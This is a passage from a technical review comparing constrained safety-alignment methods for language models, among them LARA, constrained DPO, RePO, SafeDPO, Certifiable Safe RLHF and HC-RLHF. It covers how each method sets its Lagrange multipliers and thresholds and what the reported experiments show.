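For a real model, Chittepu and colleagues replace the exact averages with sample averages. The frozen model generates 20 responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, and the reward and cost models score them once. Testing another λ only changes the weights on the stored scores, so it requires no new responses. To allow for differences between these prompts and those the system will receive in use, they repeat the search on 10,000 random resamplings of the data and take the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. The resampling takes about two minutes.

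They also prove that the estimate approaches the true λ as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. However, the proof requires an error term to be small enough relative to the curvature of g, and with the 20 responses per prompt they use, that term is always too large, whatever the scale of the scores. Evidence that 20 responses are enough therefore has to come from the experiments.

Chittepu and colleagues say that LARA inherits a "soft-constraint interpretation" of safety from Safe RLHF, and they describe λ as "a shadow price for harmfulness". A shadow price is how much the best achievable objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. At λ = 0.6, loosening τ by 0.1 would increase the best achievable value of reward minus the KL penalty by about 0.06.

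The theory fits best-of-N sampling only approximately, because best-of-N always returns the top-scoring response, while the closed-form policy would sometimes return a lower-scoring one. LARA can also guide a model token by token, but Chittepu and colleagues call this a heuristic. An exact version would have to average over every possible continuation of a partial response.

### What the threshold sweep shows

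Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, after fine-tuning both on the Alpaca instruction data. They set the threshold τ to −4 for Llama because its expected cost was already low, and to 0.8 for Qwen because it needed a more permissive limit. They then tried other thresholds on Llama, with best-of-20 sampling.

| Threshold τ | λ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
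| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | – |

Picking the most helpful of 20 responses, with no penalty for harm, gives an average cost of −3.503. This already meets the limit at both τ = −2 and τ = −3, so the multiplier is 0 in both rows and they describe the same system.

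Only thresholds between about −3.5 and −4.5 make a difference. Within that range, the cost always lands slightly below the limit, as expected from a deliberately high estimate of λ. Near the lower end of that range, λ rises tenfold while the cost falls by 0.14. By then the system chooses almost entirely by cost, and it cannot go lower than the lowest-cost response among the 20. The failure at −5 is therefore a limit of choosing among 20 samples and doesn't show that the Llama model is incapable of safer responses.

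The paper offers this sweep as evidence that its threshold is "principled rather than arbitrary". The sweep shows that LARA can hit a chosen target within the feasible range, but it gives no reason to choose −4 over −3.75 or −4.25. It also leaves out the expected reward, so readers can't see how much helpfulness drops each time the threshold is lowered.

The cost scale also makes it hard to choose a threshold. Chittepu and colleagues describe training the cost model on comparisons and mention no safety labels, which leaves its zero point arbitrary. One of their results suggests that a cost of 0 doesn't separate safe responses from harmful ones. They also scored responses to 1,024 test prompts with reward and cost models released by the Safe RLHF team. By those scores, responses from best-of-N sampling with λ = 0 were highly harmful, although their average cost under LARA's own cost model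 was −3.5.

On the same test, the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen. Raising λ to 2 reduced helpfulness with little gain in harmlessness. Safe RLHF did better than LARA overall but required training on four large GPUs. LARA avoids that training but has to generate and score 20 responses to every question, so its advantage shrinks as use grows.

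On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini rated the responses almost the same at λ = 0, the calibrated value and the higher one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini itself. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF team's models, so it seems to merge the two qualities. That is plausible, but the ratings would also fit a simpler explanation, that a drop of 0.6 in the learned cost makes little difference to a reader. Human safety labels on the three sets of responses could show which explanation is right.

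### Other ways to obtain the multiplier

The method most similar to LARA is one-shot dualisation, by Huang and colleagues. They minimise the same kind of dual function before training, then train the language model once with λ fixed at the minimising value. One version uses reward and cost models, and another uses preferences.

Like primal-dual DPO, three other methods build on DPO. DPO rearranges the closed-form policy to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the language model itself.

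DPO needs comparisons that reflect r − λc, but annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) therefore relabel the data, scoring 15,000 pairs of responses with existing reward and cost models and marking the response with the higher r − λc as preferred. After training on these labels, they sample four responses from the model for each of 1,000 prompts, measure the average cost and adjust λ. Then they relabel the pairs and train again.

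Changing λ can flip the preference only in pairs where the more helpful response is also the more harmful. If that response's reward is higher by 2 and its cost by 5, the preference flips when λ passes 0.4. In theory, the new labels should be drawn at random, so that close pairs can go either way, but Liu and colleagues always pick the higher-scoring response to save computation. A narrow win then counts as much as a clear one, so the λ they find is specific to this procedure and may differ from the λ for the original problem.

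With a threshold of 0, λ settled near 0.4. The table gives the average scores on 2,000 test prompts, with the spread of the costs after the ± sign. The last column estimates the share of responses with a positive cost, assuming costs are normally distributed.

| Model | Reward | Cost | Estimated share above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 | 71% |
| DPO on reward alone | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 | 75% |
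| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 | 13% |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 | 22% |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues identify the last model as the best because it has the highest reward of those that meet the limit. They say their approach provides a strong safety guarantee, but it covers only the average. Nearly half of this model's responses may be on the harmful side of zero. When asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, it listed steps such as finding and scouting a route, while the λ = 1 model discussed licences and customs declarations. This is the clearest case so far of a model that satisfies a soft constraint but is still unsafe by ordinary standards.

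The other two DPO methods avoid relabelling. The closed-form policy for r − λc equals the best policy for reward alone, multiplied by exp(−λc/β) and rescaled. Developers can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the resulting model as the reference model when training for harmlessness. Stepwise alignment (SACPO), by Wachi and colleagues (2024), works this way. Du and colleagues object that SACPO has no way of finding λ and that its guarantees weaken without limit as the chosen λ moves away from the right value. The SACPO model they tested used β/λ = 0.025, or λ = 4 at their β of 0.1.

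Du and colleagues reach their own method, primal-dual DPO, by a different derivation. They write the cost in terms of the reward and the trained policy, then let a model trained by DPO on helpfulness stand in for the reward. The reference model cancels out of the resulting loss, which becomes

−log σ((β/λ) · (log[π(safer)/π_r(safer)] − log[π(more harmful)/π_r(more harmful)]))

where π_r is the model trained for helpfulness. This is ordinary DPO on the harmlessness comparisons, with π_r as the reference model and β/λ in place of β. At a fixed λ, it appears to be the same objective as SACPO's second stage, so differences between the two in experiments probably come from details of training. What primal-dual DPO adds is a procedure for updating λ.

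| Method | How it obtains λ | Limit in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| LARA | Binary search on stored responses | −4 and 0.8 |
| One-shot dualisation | Minimises the dual function, then trains once | A chosen improvement over the starting model |
| Constrained DPO | Adjusts it between rounds of DPO | 0 |
| SACPO | Developers supply it | Not enforced in training |
| Primal-dual DPO, fixed λ | Developers choose 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Not enforced in training |
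| Primal-dual DPO, adaptive λ | Starts at 2 and adjusts it over 20 steps | 1.495 |

SACPO therefore amounts to a fixed penalty, like the fixed version of primal-dual DPO, even though its derivation begins with a constraint.

### Multipliers that oscillate

Multipliers adjusted during training, as in Safe RLHF, can oscillate. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, attribute this to the policy and the multiplier overshooting in turn as each adjusts to the other.

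The simplest example has two numbers, x and y, and the objective xy. One update raises x in proportion to y, and the other lowers y in proportion to x. The solution is x = y = 0, but each pair of updates moves the numbers around that point and slightly farther from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, so after 100 steps it is about 64% larger. The average over all the steps can still approach the solution, which is all that standard theory guarantees. But developers release the last model, not an average of all the models from training.

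Li and colleagues' remedy is to anticipate the next change. In their language-model experiment, the update for λ uses twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the cost was 2 above the limit at the last step and is 1 above it now, the ordinary rule still raises λ, while the new rule leaves it unchanged because the cost is already falling. They prove that the full method, which also applies a prediction step to the policy, converges to the solution when the policy can be any distribution over responses. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets within some distance of the solution, which depends on the errors in each update.

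They illustrate this with a choice between two responses, where the probability of the higher-reward response is capped at 0.3. The correct multiplier is 1. With step sizes of 0.6, the new method converges but the ordinary one never does. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that the ordinary method would also converge if both step sizes were below about 0.24, because the KL penalty would then damp the swings.

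The same caution applies to their test on a 7-billion-parameter model, which used the released Safe RLHF reward and cost models. The new rule met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary rule ended with worse safety. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that would make the ordinary rule unstable, including 0.5 for λ, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The experiment therefore shows that anticipation makes training more tolerant of a bad setting, but not that well-tuned training oscillates. Du and colleagues also used 0.5 in their adaptive version, so the setting isn't unrealistic.

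LARA and one-shot dualisation avoid this problem because they find λ using responses that stay fixed as λ changes. But one-shot dualisation computes λ for the ideal policy, which a neural network may not reach, as Li and colleagues point out. If the trained model's cost misses the threshold, the procedure doesn't correct it. A developer could measure the cost after training and adjust λ, but repeating this would make the method iterative again.

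### Reading a threshold off the starting model

All of these methods need a threshold, or a multiplier in its place, from outside the method. Basing the threshold on the starting model's average cost, as Chittepu and colleagues do, keeps the limit within reach and ensures that it has an effect, unlike τ = −2 in their sweep. It also partly makes up for the missing zero point, because if every cost shifted, the starting model's average would shift too, and the developers would presumably move the threshold with it.

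A formal version of the same idea limits the change in average cost from the reference model, as one-shot dualisation does. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that this differs from an absolute limit. If average cost must fall by 2, a model that starts at +5 may finish at +3, while one that starts at −3 must reach −5. The required reduction is the same, but the first model can remain far more harmful.

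Latham and Moharrami use an absolute limit. Their first reward represents the target users, and their second represents the welfare of a protected group and must stay above a minimum. To check that the minimum is achievable, they consider a greedy policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated second reward. If this policy exceeds the minimum by more than the possible estimation error, the limit is feasible. If the constraint were on a cost instead, the greedy policy would always give the response with the lowest estimated cost.

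The starting model and the greedy policy are the two ends of the useful range, so developers could also set the threshold a fixed fraction of the way between them. In LARA's sweep, −4 lies about halfway between the cost with no penalty (−3.503) and the lowest cost reached (−4.519). A fraction doesn't depend on the cost model's scale or zero point, but the same fraction means something different for a model that seldom causes harm than for one that often does.

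These rules base the limit on what a particular model can do, so a more harmful model gets a looser limit. They don't establish how much harm is acceptable. If LARA's two cost scales are comparable, the Qwen model received the looser threshold because it started out more harmful. Otherwise, comparing the thresholds of −4 and 0.8 doesn't show which system is safer.

Using the starting model as a benchmark makes more sense when people have already accepted that model for the intended use. A company or regulator could then defend the standard "no more harmful than the version now in use." This justification doesn't apply to models fine-tuned on Alpaca data, since Safe RLHF's annotators found about half of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful.

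Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) suggest instead placing the limit where a learned score stops tracking true quality, because improving the score beyond that point no longer means a better response. For a cost model, this would show how low a threshold can usefully go, but finding that point requires an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgments. It would not show how much harm is acceptable, since the cost model could remain reliable well below that level or become unreliable before reaching it.

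### Choosing by sweep

Du and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose one that balanced helpfulness and harmlessness well. The table gives the results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, with a run at a fixed λ for comparison.

| Setting | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| τ = 1.495 (chosen) | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| τ = 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| τ = 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |
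| Fixed λ = 3 | −10.60 | 0.14 |

In these figures, the fixed multiplier does better than the chosen threshold on both scores, although Du and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that adapting λ improved their results. They don't explain the discrepancy. Changing the threshold by 0.005 moves the reward by almost 6 points, which suggests that 20 training steps were too few for the threshold to control the outcome precisely. The chosen threshold is also above 0 on the Safe RLHF project's cost scale, so it allows responses to be harmful on average.

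Choosing a threshold this way is close to choosing a penalty weight, since each binding threshold has its own λ. A developer who looks through LARA's sweep and picks τ = −4 also picks λ = 0.605, and weighs helpfulness against harm just as someone trying a list of weights would.

The threshold still has advantages over a weight once the choice is made. If the reward model is replaced, or users start asking riskier questions, the developers can search again with τ = −4 to find the new λ, whereas they would have to choose a weight again. A threshold is also easier to set near the edge of what is feasible. Between τ = −4.25 and −4.5, λ rises from 1.7 to 17.4, so weights of 2, 5 and 10 would produce nearly identical systems.

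These advantages depend on keeping the threshold fixed. If developers run a new sweep for every model and choose the most attractive row each time, the threshold changes with the trade-off and constrains them no more than a weight would. To work as a limit, a threshold needs a justification that doesn't depend on how much it reduces helpfulness. A sweep could help supply one if it included the share of responses that annotators judge harmful at each threshold. Developers could then decide on an acceptable share first and look up the threshold that achieves it. Neither of these two sweeps includes that share.

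## Penalising each violation: RePO, SafeDPO and Certifiable Safe RLHF

Even a well-justified threshold on average cost lets very cautious responses offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". Its method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost c with the rectified cost max(c, 0), so every harmless response has a cost of 0 and cannot offset a harmful one. SafeDPO reorders preference data for the same purpose. Certifiable Safe RLHF puts a fixed weight on violations, but it measures them on the average cost.

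### A growing multiplier with rectified costs

In the three-response example from the start of the report, rectifying changes the costs from −4, −1 and +5 to 0, 0 and +5. With β = 1, the closed form gives probabilities proportional to 1, e and exp(2 − 5λ). The table shows how the best policy changes as λ rises under each kind of cost, with probabilities listed in the order refusal, careful answer, harmful answer.

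| λ | Signed cost | Rectified cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.59, 0.36, 0.05 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.27, 0.72, 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.00 |
| Growing without bound | 1, 0, 0 | 0.27, 0.73, 0 |

With signed costs, a large λ makes the model refuse every time. With rectified costs, a large λ leads to the hard-constraint solution (0.27, 0.73, 0), because λ no longer affects the relative odds of the refusal and the careful answer. At λ = 2, only about one response in 11,000 is harmful. Signed costs remove harm faster at first, leaving 5% harmful responses at λ = 0.5 compared with 14% for rectified costs, because they reward refusals as well as penalising harm.

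### How RePO trains

RePO starts from the hard constraint that Safe RLHF abandoned, a cost of at most 0 for every response the model gives to any prompt in the dataset. Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · E[max(c(x, y), 0)]

when λ takes whatever non-negative value makes the result smallest. As with the ordinary Lagrangian, the equivalence depends on λ having no upper bound.

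Each training step samples a batch of responses from the current model, and the cost model sorts them into harmless (cost at most 0) and harmful. For harmless responses, PPO raises the reward and ignores the cost. For harmful ones, it uses the Safe RLHF combination of the reward and cost advantages, (A_r − λ · A_c) / (1 + λ). Then λ rises by a small multiple of the batch's average rectified cost.

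Since that average is never negative, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 when training Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama-3.2-3B. Nearly every batch contains some harm, so a long enough run will reach the cap, after which RePO applies a fixed penalty to violations.

The update also follows the theorem only loosely. A harmful response can have a negative cost advantage if its cost is lower than the critic's estimate, and the cost term then makes that response more likely. This may help a very harmful model improve gradually, but it doesn't penalise every violation.

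### RePO against Safe RLHF

The most direct evidence about offsetting comes from an experiment that Peng and colleagues ran with five random seeds. Alpaca-7B's average cost on the training set was already below 0, so Safe RLHF's constraint was met from the start, even though nearly half of the model's responses were harmful. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still harmful under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

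They also compared finished models. The table's second column gives the change in average reward from the starting model, and the next two columns use the cost model that the Safe RLHF team released. The last column gives the share of responses that GPT-4o graded above 5 out of 10 for safety.

| Model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Cost at most 0 | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
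| Alpaca-7B, start | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, start | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

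RePO has the highest share of safe responses on both models by both measures, without reducing the average reward. The cost-model figures are somewhat biased in its favour, because the same cost model supplied the training signal. GPT-4o, a more independent judge, rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe. The GPT-4o evaluation used mostly different prompts, on subjects such as hate speech and physical danger, so the gap between the cost model's 96% and GPT-4o's 72% doesn't directly measure the cost model's error.

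Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but other settings differed too. For Alpaca-7B, they used the released Beaver-v1, which the Safe RLHF team had trained. For Llama-3.2-3B, they trained both models themselves. The learning rate they list for RePO is 2.5 times the one for Safe RLHF. For RePO only, they also list a scaling that shrinks the reward's part of the update to a twentieth, which makes cost count 20 times as heavily relative to reward before λ has any effect. The batch counts are therefore better evidence for rectification than the final scores.

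### Errors close to zero

Rectification makes the zero point matter more. Suppose the cost model in the three-response example wrongly gives the harmful answer a cost of −0.1. Its rectified cost is then 0, so raising λ doesn't make the answer less likely, and the model gives it 67% of the time. With signed costs, λ = 1 would still keep it to 12%, because the refusal has a much lower cost.

An error that still leaves a harmful answer's score above zero is less damaging, but correcting for it takes a much larger λ. If the answer scores +0.1 instead of +5, reducing its share to 1% requires λ = 50 instead of λ = 1. The penalty is weakest for responses that score just above zero, where a cost model is also most likely to be wrong.

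These errors are common. Peng and colleagues report that their own smaller cost model scored 86% of responses on the correct side of zero, about the same as the later Safe RLHF cost models. Training makes the problem worse because it reinforces responses with a high reward and no penalty, including harmful ones that the cost model has missed. Developers could require a cost of at most, say, −1 instead of 0, but this would also penalise careful answers that score between −1 and 0.

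### SafeDPO

SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues (2025), uses safety labels directly. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response, a rejected response and a yes-or-no safety label for each response (*Suan*, 2026). If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, SafeDPO swaps them (*BSO*, 2026). It then trains with the ordinary DPO loss plus a safety margin Δ, which applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) contrasts this single stage of training with methods that state an explicit constraint.

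SafeDPO's swap corresponds to a hard constraint on each response, whereas Safe RLHF limits the average cost, although Chittepu and colleagues call SafeDPO a direct-alignment variant of Safe RLHF. If every harmful response had a reward of minus infinity, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that a safe response always beats a harmful one, as it does in the swapped data. DPO fits such data by widening the gap between the two responses without limit, so the harmful response's probability tends to zero.

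In the three-response example, the refusal and the careful answer both beat the harmful answer every time. Annotators prefer the careful answer to the refusal 73% of the time because of the difference in reward. The model that best fits these comparisons at β = 1 is (0.27, 0.73, 0), which is again the hard-constraint solution. The margin doesn't change this ideal result, because the gap between safe and harmful responses is already unlimited. In training that stops early, it would push them further apart. *BSO* notes that the margin is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the objective.

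The loss contains no cost model, multiplier or threshold. The safety labels replace all three, so the annotators' instructions determine the limit. Developers still choose β and Δ.

The argument for a zero probability needs several conditions:

- Every prompt must have at least one safe response that the reference model could give.
- The comparisons must cover the harmful responses that the model would otherwise produce.
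- The labels must be right. If mistakes let the harmful answer win one comparison in ten against the careful one, the fitted odds between them stop at nine to one in the example.

Pairs of two harmful responses are also a problem. Both rewards are minus infinity, so neither response should win, but the swapping rule keeps the original order. Training on such a pair makes the more helpful response more likely relative to the other, even though both are harmful.

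### When a fixed penalty is exact

A fixed weight can exactly enforce a limit on average cost if it applies only to the excess. Let v be the amount by which a policy's average cost exceeds τ, or 0 if it doesn't, and let λ* be the right multiplier for the constrained problem. By the definition of λ*, breaking the limit by v can improve reward minus the KL penalty by at most λ* · v. A penalty of λ · v with λ greater than λ* therefore exceeds any gain from the violation, so the best policy meets the limit.

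In the example with τ = −3, λ* is about 0.64. Weights of 1, 10 and 100 on the excess would all give the same policy, with an average cost of exactly −3. An ordinary fixed penalty of 1 would overshoot to −3.64, because it keeps penalising cost after the model has met the limit. Developers who use an exact penalty only need a weight that is large enough, which is much easier to guess than the precise weight an ordinary penalty needs.

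Without the KL penalty, a finite weight can enforce a ban on every harmful response. The weight must exceed the harmful response's reward advantage over the best safe response, divided by the harmful response's cost. This threshold is 1/5 in the example, but it would be 10 if the harmful response had a cost of only 0.1.

### What "certifiable" covers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply a penalty of this type. Their training objective, before the usual KL term, is

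E[r(x, y)] − λ · max(E[c(x, y)] − d, 0)

with λ fixed and d as the threshold. The maximum lies outside the average, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. The cost model is a classifier whose output runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), which at least rules out large negative costs. But in a batch of 16 responses, seven clear violations and nine harmless responses would average 0.44 and incur no penalty at a threshold of 0.5.

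The certificate is a theorem that the best policy's average cost is at most d + ε if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε. A larger violation would incur a penalty greater than any reward could offset. One step of the proof assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative expected reward. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, λ has to be at least 2R_max/ε.

Unlike the exact-penalty argument, this theorem doesn't require a finite λ*, but it allows a violation of up to ε. It applies to the average learned cost of the ideal policy. It doesn't bound the cost of individual responses, errors in the cost model or the gap between PPO's policy and the ideal one.

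The published settings make even this guarantee hard to apply. Pandit and colleagues use λ = 20 and clip scores at 50. If R_max is 50, then ε is 2.5, which is larger than the range of the cost, so the theorem rules nothing out. Keeping ε to 0.05 would require a λ of at least 1,000.

The thresholds are −0.4 and −0.5. No model could meet them as written, since an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative. The penalty would never switch off, so the method would reduce to a fixed penalty of 20. Pandit and colleagues may instead have entered d with the sign that the Safe RLHF paper uses, in which case τ is 0.4 or 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would match the line between safe and unsafe scores in their plots, but it would allow half of all responses to be certain violations.

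An experiment with different weights fits the literal reading slightly better. With λ between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) remained on the unsafe side. At λ = 30 every response was on the safe side, but helpfulness dropped considerably. An exact penalty shouldn't behave this way, because all weights above λ* give the same solution. Noise between batches could also explain the drop, since it can trigger the penalty even when the overall average is within the limit. Either way, the researchers chose the weight by trying several, as users of ordinary fixed penalties do.

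### Separating the penalty from the cost model

Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the training objective, so they trained all four combinations. They tested the resulting models on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks. Human evaluators and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
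|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty on the excess | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed penalty on the excess | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helps on its own, and the two together help more than the sum of their separate gains. The agreement between people and WildGuard makes the safety result more credible. The experiment can't show that the improvement comes from penalising only the excess, because none of the four runs used a plain fixed penalty of 20. A heavier weight on harm might have produced the same improvement.

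### Keywords or a misplaced zero

The new cost model is a response to the criticism that the Safe RLHF cost model's scores depend more on alarming words than on meaning. Pandit and colleagues asked how a character in a book could pick a lock, and the answer was that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model scored this answer 0.80, on the unsafe side. It gave 0.70 to a flat refusal to explain social engineering, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

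A larger test used XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution that contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording and 200 harmful prompts. The researchers had both cost models score Safe RLHF's responses. On the harmless prompts, human judges counted 221 appropriate answers, compared with 225 according to the new cost model's scores and 18 according to the Safe RLHF cost model's. On the harmful prompts, the judges counted 179 correct refusals, compared with 187 according to the new model's scores and 14 according to the Safe RLHF model's.

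These figures could come from sensitivity to keywords, since refusals often repeat the dangerous words, or from a cut-off in the wrong place. Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data. It classified 956 as harmful, including 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported 85 to 96% for their cost models on their own test data. The Safe RLHF model gives signed scores with no fixed range, so a comparison on a scale from 0 to 1 depends on how the researchers convert them. A poor conversion would make almost every example look harmful, whatever words it contained.

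A ranking test could distinguish between the two explanations. A misplaced cut-off doesn't change the order of the responses, but a model that reacts to keywords would often rank a harmless answer about lock-picking as more harmful than a mildly worded harmful one.

Pandit and colleagues also argue theoretically that comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero. They consider a response labelled safe that annotators repeatedly judge more harmful than a safer one whose cost is −0.9. If comparisons outnumber labels by about two to one, as they would with five responses and one label each, the best-fitting cost for the first response is about +0.1. But the published Safe RLHF loss doesn't have this imbalance, because it adds label terms for both responses to every comparison. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the best-fitting cost is −0.45, so the response still counts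 as safe.

Their own model learned from 2,500 labelled examples. After training on Safe RLHF data, it classified 97% of the same 1,000 test examples correctly. The labels on their curated examples follow the rule that anything with possible malicious use is unsafe, whatever the user's intent. In one example, a user asked how citizens in a dystopian story could get information past surveillance, and the response suggested coded artwork, messages in bottles and encrypted networks. The human label was "unsafe", and the new cost model also classified the response as unsafe, with a score of 0.994. Many writers would find this rule too strict, even when it is applied by a model that captures meaning well.

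### Safety with probability close to one at inference time

Pandit and colleagues also penalise violations response by response, but only at inference. They use best-of-N sampling, choosing the candidate with the highest r − λ · max(c − d, 0). If at least one candidate has a cost within the threshold d and λ is at least R_max/ε, the chosen response has a cost of at most d + ε. In a test on 80 prompts with ten candidates each, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

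The guarantee does not hold when every candidate is harmful. If a jailbreak gets a harmful response 80% of the time, ten independent candidates will all be harmful in about 11% of cases. A system could refuse whenever no candidate passes, but it would still depend on the cost model to recognise a safe candidate.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their system, InferenceGuard, steers a frozen model and aims for responses that stay within a safety budget with probability approaching one. It treats each token as an action and tracks the remaining budget, which starts at the threshold and shrinks as the response incurs cost. Once the budget runs out, the objective assigns an infinite penalty.

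If exhausting the budget incurs an infinite penalty, a policy with any chance of doing so has an infinite expected penalty. A policy with a finite expected penalty must therefore stay within the budget with probability one. This is a hard constraint on each response's total cost, rather than on the average across responses, although the budget must be above zero.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Costs must never be negative, because otherwise a later safe passage could restore the budget after a violation. A function that measures harm must already exist, and some policy must be able to respond within the budget. The system must also solve the resulting decision problem, though in practice it approximates the solution. InferenceGuard uses a small critic network, trained on the model's internal states, to guide a search over possible continuations. Ji and colleagues also replace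 the infinite penalty with a large finite one and support this change with additional theory.

InferenceGuard produced safe responses 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B, which is well short of certainty, and 100% with Beaver-v3. The Beaver-v3 result is partly due to the model itself, which had already been through three rounds of Safe RLHF.

Even a perfect test score can't show that the probability of a violation is zero. If 1,000 independent responses contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that answers a million similar prompts would give about 3,000 harmful responses.

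## Limiting uncertainty and tail risk: HC-RLHF and stochastic dominance

A finite sample of responses gives only an estimate of a model's average cost, so a model can appear to meet a limit that it breaks. HC-RLHF, which Chittepu and colleagues published in 2025, keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost and adds a limit on the chance of this mistake. An average can also hide how bad the worst responses are. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a later method by some of the same researchers, addresses this problem.

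### A procedure that can return no model

HC-RLHF applies the Seldonian framework, a general design for machine-learning algorithms from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where values up to 0 are acceptable, and chooses a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

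Pr(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the random draw of the data. If developers set δ = 0.1 and ran the whole procedure many times on fresh data, at most one run in ten would return an unacceptable solution.

In one demonstration, Thomas and colleagues had an algorithm adjust insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, with the requirement that low blood sugar become no more common than under the original doses. The algorithm met this requirement in all 200 trials, whereas an ordinary algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often made it more common.

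For HC-RLHF, g is the average cost minus the threshold τ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train a candidate model on the training set.
3. Let the candidate answer the safety-test prompts, score the responses with the cost model, and calculate an upper bound on the average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

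In the theory, "No Solution Found" counts as a safe outcome. The developers then decide what to do and may go back to the base model.

### The bound and the training margin

The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

upper bound = c̄ + t · s / √m

Here c̄ is the average cost of the m test responses, s is their standard deviation, and t is a number that grows as δ shrinks. Chittepu and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test responses, which makes t about 1.28. If s is 10, the margin added to the average is 0.20. With τ = 0, a candidate with an average cost of −0.5 passes the test, and one with an average cost of −0.1 fails.

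The published HC-RLHF pseudocode compares the bound with 0 for every value of τ, which is correct only when τ = 0. For any other threshold, the definition of g requires subtracting τ from each cost before computing the bound.

Training uses a much larger margin than the test. The candidate has to satisfy

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where K combines one term for the size of the training batch, multiplied by 4, and one for the size of the test set, multiplied by 2. The researchers chose these multiples because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice. The extra caution is there because training checks the same data again and again, so a candidate can look safer on that data than it is.

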